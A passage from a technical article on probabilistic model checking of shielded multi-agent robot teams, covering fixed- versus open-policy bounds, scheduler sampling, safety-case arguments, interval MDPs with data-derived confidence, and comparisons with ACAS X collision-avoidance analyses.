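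Testing many versions also weakens the result. Suppose an engineer trains 20 versions of a team, each with a true collision probability of 3 in 10,000, and keeps any version that completes 10,000 clean runs. Each version passes with probability 0.05, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The engineer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on fresh runs.

### Sampling schedulers

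A simulation can also try many policies instead of one. Plasma Lab, a statistical model checker from the French research institute Inria, does this for MDPs. By default, it picks a new random scheduler (a policy) for each run, according to Inria's *Probability estimation for MDPs*. The result is an average over random schedulers, so it neither bounds the probability across all policies nor gives the probability for any particular team.

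The user can search for the maximum with an algorithm called smart sampling. It simulates a large set of random schedulers, discards at least half, and uses the freed simulation time on the rest until it has found the best candidate. Apart from sampling error, the estimate for that candidate is a lower bound on the true maximum. Inria warns that the kind of scheduler the program is looking for may exist even if the program doesn't find one.

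The worst scheduler is easy to miss because it may need the right choice in many states. Suppose a collision requires one particular joint action out of 25 in each of five states. A random scheduler picks all five with probability 1/25⁵, about one in ten million, so a search through 10,000 random schedulers has about a 0.1% chance of finding the collision. PRISM avoids this problem by comparing the 25 actions in each state separately.

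Even if the sample contains the worst scheduler, testing may not identify it. If that scheduler causes a collision in one run out of 10,000 and is simulated 100 times in the first round, those runs will most likely contain no collisions, and it will look as safe as the others.

Sampling has one advantage over PRISM's maximum when robots see only part of the state. If the program samples a separate rule for each robot, based only on what that robot observes, a real team could follow any scheduler the program finds. A high collision rate is then a problem that the designer has to fix, whereas a high PRISM maximum might depend on information that no robot has.

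### Retraining, coordination and scale

| | One policy, exact | One policy, simulated | All policies, PRISM bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After retraining | Repeat the check | Repeat the runs | Still valid |
| Rare harm by the current team | Included | Easy to miss | Included, perhaps overstated |
| Harm only other policies cause | Not covered | Not covered | Included |
| Realistic rate | Yes | Yes, with sampling error | Only a range |
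| Large teams | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |

Even a small change to a policy can invalidate an earlier test result. In one of the taxi runs, the network at first met the fuel requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights, which raised the share of states with an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. The share includes many states that the taxi never visits, so it can rise while a decision on the taxi's actual route gets worse. Gross found the fault by model-checking the edited network, and one more edit fixed it. *COOL-MC* (2026), an application of the tool to bridge maintenance, reports a bridge failure probability of 3.55% for one trained policy and recommends a new check after every modification.

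Open-policy bounds still hold after the agents are retrained, because retraining only changes choices that the model already leaves open. The bounds don't carry over to different shields or a different environment, and neither do results for a single policy. For example, when Gross added a third job to the taxi task, two of the six networks that had always completed two jobs never completed the third.

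Simulation can easily miss rare coordinated behaviour. Suppose each of two robots makes an odd move in one run out of 1,000, and they collide only if both make it in the same run. If the moves are independent, this happens once in a million runs, so 10,000 runs will almost certainly include no collision. But two networks trained on the same data may react to the same cue, such as a warning light. The robots could then collide in one run out of 1,000, and a simulator without the light would never show it. An open-policy check includes this collision whatever causes the moves, as long as the shields permit both at once.

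Testing the robots separately doesn't help, because each robot's odd move is harmless on its own. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when checking agents individually is enough to guarantee a team's safety.

Fixing the policy helps most with scale when the policy is nearly deterministic. A policy that gives every permitted action a positive probability, as many learning algorithms' policies do during training, can reach every state that the open model can reach. The resulting chain has no choices to compare, but it has just as many states. Simulation isn't limited by the number of states, though rarer events require more runs.

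An analyst can also check a limited set of policies, rather than just one or all of them. Gross and colleagues considered a taxi whose fuel gauge does not distinguish between certain levels. In each state, they left open every action that the network would choose at any of those levels, and the model checker returned a best and a worst case. An analyst who expects only minor retraining could similarly leave open the choice between actions that the network scores almost equally. This would give a narrower range than the full open-policy bounds, but that range would hold only while the retrained policy stayed within those choices.

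A fixed-policy result is most useful for describing expected performance, for instance when an engineer is choosing between two trained teams. If both teams use the same shields in the same environment, their open-policy bounds are identical and cannot be used to tell which team is better. Open-policy bounds are most useful when the policies are unknown or may still change, because they describe what the shields guarantee whatever the policies are.

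Comparing the two results also helps show whether the shields account for a team's safety. If a trained team collides with probability 0.0001 and the open-policy maximum is 0.0002, the shields keep the risk low whatever the robots learn. If the maximum is 0.4 for the same team, the analysis does not show that the shields are responsible for the low collision rate. The rate may depend on what the robots have learned, and it could rise after the next training run.

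## Using the bounds as evidence in a safety case

PRISM's bounds describe a model, but a site owner or regulator has to make decisions about real robots. Engineers connect the bounds to those decisions in a safety case, a document that states a claim about a system, presents evidence and argues that the evidence supports the claim. The writer usually splits a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Many engineers draw this argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), as a diagram of goals (the claims), strategies (the reasoning that divides a goal into subgoals) and solutions (the evidence).

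### A case for two warehouse robots

Suppose two shielded robots share a warehouse and work in shifts of 1,000 steps. The top claim could be: "During a shift, the deployed robots reach an unsafe state with probability at most 0.001." PRISM's upper bound for the shielded model is 0.0004. That result supports the top claim only if seven further claims hold:

| Further claim | How it can fail | How to support it |
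|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through the shield | A remote operator drives the motors directly | Make the shield the only route to the motors, and compare logs of permitted and executed actions |
| The model covers all real transitions, observations and starting states | A cable on the floor turns a robot sideways, which never happens in the model | Replay recorded runs through the model |
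| "Unsafe" captures the real hazard | A load sticks out into the next cell | Review the label with people who work in the warehouse |
| The model includes a fallback after shield failure | The model stops at the failure, but the robots drive on | Model the fallback and test it on the robots |
| The time horizon fits | Shifts last 3,000 steps | Compare the horizon with operating logs |
| The checked shield is the deployed one | One robot misses an update | Compare checksums at start-up |
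| The tool is sound | The calculation stops too early | Use interval iteration or a certificate |

The gap between 0.0004 and 0.001 has to cover any occasional failure of these claims. If a radio fault lets commands bypass the shield in one shift out of 500, and nobody knows what the robots do then, the case can support no limit lower than 0.0004 + 0.002 = 0.0024. Improving the shield would not solve this, because even a PRISM bound of 0 would leave 0.002. Other claims, such as the correctness of the "unsafe" label, are either true in every shift or false in every shift. A wrong label has no failure rate to add, so only review and testing can deal with it.

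Assumptions about observations are easy to overlook. A shield can keep a robot out of every state labeled "collision", but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the model assumes perfect vision, the bound depends on that assumption.

Yang and Yoshida allow their compiler's inputs to be "conservative abstractions" of the real system. When engineers are unsure which observations or starting states are possible, listing too many is generally the cautious choice, since each shield must then guard against more possibilities. But listing too many transitions can be dangerous. The compiler accepts a joint action if it can lead to a safe state, so an extra transition may make a harmful action look acceptable. The PRISM model, by contrast, must include every harmful outcome that could occur.

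### From the checked shield to the motors

Some learning programs bypass the shield on purpose. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) periodically rebuild a shield from the data an agent collects. In 5% of steps, the agent chooses at random from all actions, including those the shield forbids, because a cautious early shield could otherwise keep it away from places it needs to learn about. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one such random choice is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An upper bound for the shielded model therefore does not cover this kind of training.

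Mismatches can also arise when people copy models and shields by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of this work for grid environments. One function call writes a PRISM model from the environment, a second component computes the shield from that model, and a wrapper applies the shield at every training step. This leaves fewer places for a mismatch, but an error in the environment's code would reach the model, the shield and the test runs, so comparing them would not reveal it.

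### Fallbacks and time limits

If the PRISM model ends at a shield failure, the safety case has to add the risk that follows. Let h be the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state once the fallback has taken over. Then

P(unsafe) ≤ Pmax(unsafe before any failure) + Pmax(failure) × h

In the warehouse, the three values might be 0.0002, 0.01 and 0.02, which give 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0004. h can come from a model of the fallback or from tests. For example, 150 independent emergency stops without a collision would support h ≤ 0.02 with 95% confidence, provided the tests resemble the situations in which the shields fail. With no evidence about the fallback, h has to be 1, and the total rises to 0.0102, about ten times the site's limit.

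Some shields never signal a failure, so the probability of "fail" is 0 by design. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a shield that normally permits only actions below a risk threshold. If no action qualifies, the shield permits the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe. To find out how often the shield misses its threshold, an analyst should label the states where no action qualifies and query that label.

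Such states can be common. Brorholt and colleagues use the same rule, and at first their cautious shields relied on it most of the time. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, the shield kept relying on it. The final policies in that task reached an unsafe state in 8.3% of episodes, above both the shield's 5% threshold and the 7.3% rate for agents trained without a shield.

Time limits need similar care. If a warehouse shift lasted 3,000 steps, and each block of 1,000 steps began in one of the model's starting states, the bound for the whole shift would be 1 − (1 − 0.0004)³, or about 0.0012, which exceeds the limit of 0.001.

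The shield's own lookahead is a separate setting, and a small change in it can greatly affect safety. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With lookaheads of up to 75 steps, the final policies reached an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the rate was 0.0%. In another task, where an agent flies near a gravity well, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%.

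### A published case for an inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) turns PRISM results into an assurance case (a broader term that includes safety cases). Its example is a robot that visits four waypoints in a nuclear storage facility. The robot must stay out of forbidden zones and end its mission if the battery runs low. A safety wrapper, which works much like a shield, checks each command before it reaches the motors. The wrapper slows the robot when it measures raised radiation and stops it at a critical level, after which the robot waits for people to retrieve it.

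The researchers wrote a plugin that runs PRISM whenever an engineer saves the property file. It then writes a GSN argument whose top goal is that the system satisfies the properties. Each property has its own subgoal, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as the solution. This prevents copying errors. But the plugin reacts to changes in the property file, so an engineer who changes only the model or the wrapper apparently has to start a new run.

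Engineers can also tag claims that need further evidence once the robot is in use. Abeywickrama and colleagues plan to have monitors reopen a claim if the robot's behaviour contradicts an assumption, but they have so far built only the design-time part. They relate the plan to principles that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published jointly in 2024, which call for safety documentation that evolves with the system.

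The PRISM model is a Markov chain, so it fixes the robot's behaviour and leaves no policies open. The paper prints the whole model, so readers can check how strong the evidence is. Each move takes the robot into a forbidden zone with probability 0.01, and a mission has at most four moves, so the probability of entering one during a mission cannot exceed 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 0.039. This result depends almost entirely on the constant 0.01, which is an illustrative value. If the constant were 0.05, the limit would be about 0.185.

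The printed model also has a timing problem. The robot's moves and the wrapper's mode changes share no action names, so PRISM runs them one at a time in random order. After a critical radiation reading, the robot has a one-half probability of moving again before the wrapper stops it. If the file began with `mdp` instead, PRISM's worst case would include a wrapper that never reacts in time. To model a wrapper that reacts within the same step, the modeller would have to give the two modules shared action names.

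One of the printed properties does not match its description. The description is a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slow mode, and the formula is

```
P>=1 [ F (rad=1 & sw=1) ]
```

This property requires every mission to reach a state with warning-level radiation and the slow mode, so a mission that never encounters such radiation makes it false even if the wrapper works perfectly. Reviewers of a safety case should therefore read the formulas as well as the sentences describing them.

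Abeywickrama and colleagues also checked the wrapper's logic with FDR4, a tool that does not use probabilities. They confirmed, for example, that the wrapper never gets stuck and always reacts the same way to the same inputs. They used the same method to check that operators cannot override the wrapper in its two restricted modes. Such checks support the claim that every action passes through the shield, which a collision probability cannot establish.

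### Uncertain transition probabilities

A modeller who does not know whether a probability is 0.01 or 0.05 can give PRISM the whole range by using an interval MDP, which has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of a single number. According to the *Uncertain Models* chapter of the PRISM manual, the first "min" or "max" in a query applies to the strategies and the second to the probabilities within their intervals.

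Suppose a robot may cross a wet patch, which causes harm with a probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05. It may also be allowed to wait, which is harmless. For the event F "unsafe", the four queries give:

| Query | Robot's choice | Probabilities | Waiting allowed | Waiting forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmaxmax` | Most harmful | Most harmful | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| `Pmaxmin` | Most harmful | Least harmful | 0.01 | 0.01 |
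| `Pminmax` | Safest | Most harmful | 0 | 0.05 |
| `Pminmin` | Safest | Least harmful | 0 | 0.01 |

A safety claim that covers every policy needs `Pmaxmax`, so the upper bound here is 0.05. `Pminmax` is easy to choose by mistake, because designers who want a cautious robot use it to find the lowest risk they can guarantee. In the example, it would give 0 if waiting is allowed, but that bound holds only if the robot waits.

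Small uncertainties add up over a long run. If the robot crosses 20 such patches, its probability of harm is between 0.18 and 0.64.

Intervals can also cover conditions that the robots can detect but the model leaves out. On the oily floor described earlier, an ordinary MDP with the average failure probability of 0.1 can underestimate the risk. An interval MDP with an interval from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound because the interval contains the failure probabilities for both oily and clean cells. An interval around the average, such as 0.08 to 0.12, would be too narrow, even if the engineers had measured the average precisely.

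The worst case over intervals can be too pessimistic when the same unknown quantity appears in several places. Suppose each of two moves slips with the same unknown probability p, between 0.2 and 0.8, and harm occurs if exactly one of them slips. The true probability of harm is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. The interval MDP, however, allows a different value of p at each point. In the worst case, the second move slips with probability 0.2 if the first slipped and 0.8 if it didn't, so the computed probability of harm is 0.8 instead of 0.5. To avoid this, an analyst can check the model separately for many fixed values of p, but must then show separately that the bound holds for the values in between.

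Probability intervals cannot account for a transition that the model omits. If the model has no transition for the robot turning sideways on a cable, that event has probability 0 in every version of the model. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. both assume that the engineers know which transitions are possible and are unsure only about their probabilities.

### Intervals from data

Galesloot and colleagues compute intervals from a fixed set of recorded runs. They first divide the permitted error probability δ by the number of transitions in the model, which gives δ_T. If the data contain N uses of an action in a state, each interval extends on both sides of the estimate by

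η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

With at least the chosen confidence, 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true probabilities at the same time.

Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions, δ is 0.05, and the robot has used an action 1,000 times in some state without an accident. Then η is about 0.073, which is also the upper limit on the accident probability. The formula is simple, but it gives wide intervals for rare events. An exact calculation for zero accidents in 1,000 attempts gives an upper limit of about 0.0105 at the same confidence. Galesloot and colleagues note that other statistical methods may give tighter intervals.

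A bound from such a model comes with a confidence level, for example "at most 0.0004, with 95% confidence". The remaining 5%, δ, limits how often the method produces a set of intervals that misses a true value. A cautious writer who wants a single figure could treat δ as the chance that the bound is worthless and add it to the bound, which gives 0.0504. To stay below the warehouse's limit of 0.001, the writer could reduce δ to 0.0005, for a total of 0.0009. Because δ appears only inside a logarithm, this takes just 43% more data at the same interval width, whereas making the intervals ten times narrower takes 100 times as much.

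Galesloot and colleagues use these intervals to build a shield that permits an action if the agent could still act safely enough afterwards, even with the worst probabilities the intervals allow. They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, every permitted action passes the same test in the real system. But like other shields that check each action separately, this one does not limit the total probability of harm over all policies. An analyst could compute that figure by running `Pmaxmax` on the interval model with the shield in place.

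Galesloot and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shields helped most when there was little data. On a Pac-Man task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield performed better than the average run without one at every dataset size.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do limit the total risk. Their 2026 method works like their earlier shield but uses the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. Every policy the shield admits stays within the threshold on the real system with the stated confidence, both during and after training.

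In the earlier example, the agent faces three successive risks, two of them optional, and the threshold is 0.2. Suppose 0.1 is only an estimate for each risk, and the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. A shield that uses the estimate permits one optional risk, because the total would then be 0.19. If the true value is 0.15, the total is 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775, well above the threshold. The robust shield uses 0.15 in its calculation and lets the agent take the first optional risk with probability at most 0.39, which keeps the worst-case total within 0.2. In the experiments of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields that relied on point estimates violated safety. Their own shields became less restrictive as more data narrowed the intervals.

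Heck and colleagues likewise say that their shields can provide provable safety with a learned model if the model has a formal guarantee of accuracy. Brorholt and colleagues compare two ways of computing intervals, and only the one based on the formula above gives such a guarantee for a finite amount of data. The other, their default, needs less data and approaches the true probabilities in the long run, but does not support a statement such as "with 95% confidence".

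*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) estimates how often a perception system misreads the state and places a confidence interval around each error rate. The shield then permits only actions that remain safe enough under the worst estimate of the current state that the intervals allow. The guarantee combines a confidence level for the perception model with a lower bound on safety that holds if that model is correct.

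All these confidence statements assume that the data come from the same conditions in which the system will later operate. If engineers record every run on a dry floor, more data will narrow the intervals but won't make them more accurate for a wet floor.

### Comparing the model with simulation and experiments

Checking the same requirement by other methods can reveal errors in a model. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, did this for a robot that hands objects to a person in a manufacturing task. They analysed a hand-built model in PRISM, ran the robot's real code in a simulator with a simulated co-worker, and experimented with a physical robot. They expressed each requirement as a logical property for PRISM, an automatic check in the simulator and a written criterion for the experiments.

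Model checking, simulation and experiments gave conflicting results at first. Webster and colleagues used the conflicts to find faults in the models and in the formal versions of the requirements, and repeated the process until the results agreed. The methods complement each other because model checking covers every run of a simplified system, experiments cover only a few runs of the real one, and simulation lies in between.

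The same comparison works for open-policy bounds, though only in one direction. If PRISM's maximum collision probability is 0.0004 per shift, 10,000 simulated shifts should contain at most four collisions on average, whatever policies the agents follow. Fifteen collisions would be strong evidence of an error in the model, the shield's software or the simulator. No collisions would be compatible with the bound, but also with a model that is wrong about some rare event.

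Aircraft collision avoidance has a longer history of probabilistic analysis. ACAS X advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) model-checked an early version in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Their model covers the last 40 seconds before two aircraft cross paths and counts a near collision if their heights differ by 100 feet or less when they cross.

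For the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. Among runs in which the pilot always followed the advice at once, the highest probability was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. In the model, a pilot who has not yet reacted to a first advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly pilots are assumed to respond.

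The pilot in this model has the same role as a robot's policy in a shielded team, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave the pilot fixed probabilities instead of leaving the choices open. An open-policy maximum would include pilots who deliberately steer towards the other aircraft. ACAS X only gives advice and cannot block harmful actions as a shield can, so this maximum would be too high to be useful. A team that includes human drivers or operators raises the same problem, and its safety case needs separate evidence for its assumptions about them.

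The guarantees also depend on how the other aircraft is assumed to move. In the 2014 model, its climb rate changes only through small random accelerations. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise existing analyses for severely restricting how the other aircraft may manoeuvre, which limits their guarantees in practice. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies model checking to neural networks that give similar advice, and states that its guarantees depend on the assumed random accelerations of both aircraft.

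von Essen and Giannakopoulou also tested how much their result depended on dividing heights and climb rates into discrete steps. The probability of a near collision fell as they made the steps smaller. This suggests that the coarse model overestimates the risk, although they stress that it does not guarantee this. An analyst of warehouse robots could do a similar test by halving the size of the grid cells and running PRISM again.

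Aviation analysts usually count near collisions as unsafe events, because this lets them treat aircraft as points and ignore their exact shapes. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), fewer than one in ten near collisions would be actual collisions. A robot designer can build in a similar margin by labelling a state unsafe when two robots are in neighbouring cells, provided the task leaves the robots enough room.

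The same review describes the risk ratio, an internationally accepted measure that divides the probability of a near collision when the system is in use by the probability when it is not. Analysts also count unnecessary alerts, which can tire pilots and make them distrust the system. Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) therefore examined operational suitability as well as safety in *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*. For a shielded team, the measure corresponding to operational suitability is the probability of reaching the goal.

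### What a report of the bounds should disclose

A reader needs enough information to repeat the calculation and to judge whether it applies to a particular team of robots. A report should therefore give:

- the lower and upper bound for each event, with the exact queries, the PRISM version, the numerical method and its maximum error
- the definitions of "unsafe" and "fail", including whether robots that swap cells count as colliding
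- the choices that the model leaves open, the behaviour that it fixes, such as that of human operators, and whether the schedulers can use information that the robots lack
- the starting states, the time limit and the shield's own lookahead
- what the robots do after a shield failure, and the evidence that this is safe
- the source of each transition probability, and for intervals the amount of data, the conditions under which the engineers collected it and the confidence level
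- checksums of the model and of every shield file, so that the operator can compare them with the files on the robots
- the maximum probability of harm without the shields, and the maximum probability of reaching the goal with them
- the changes that would make a new analysis necessary, such as a third robot, an edited shield or a different floor
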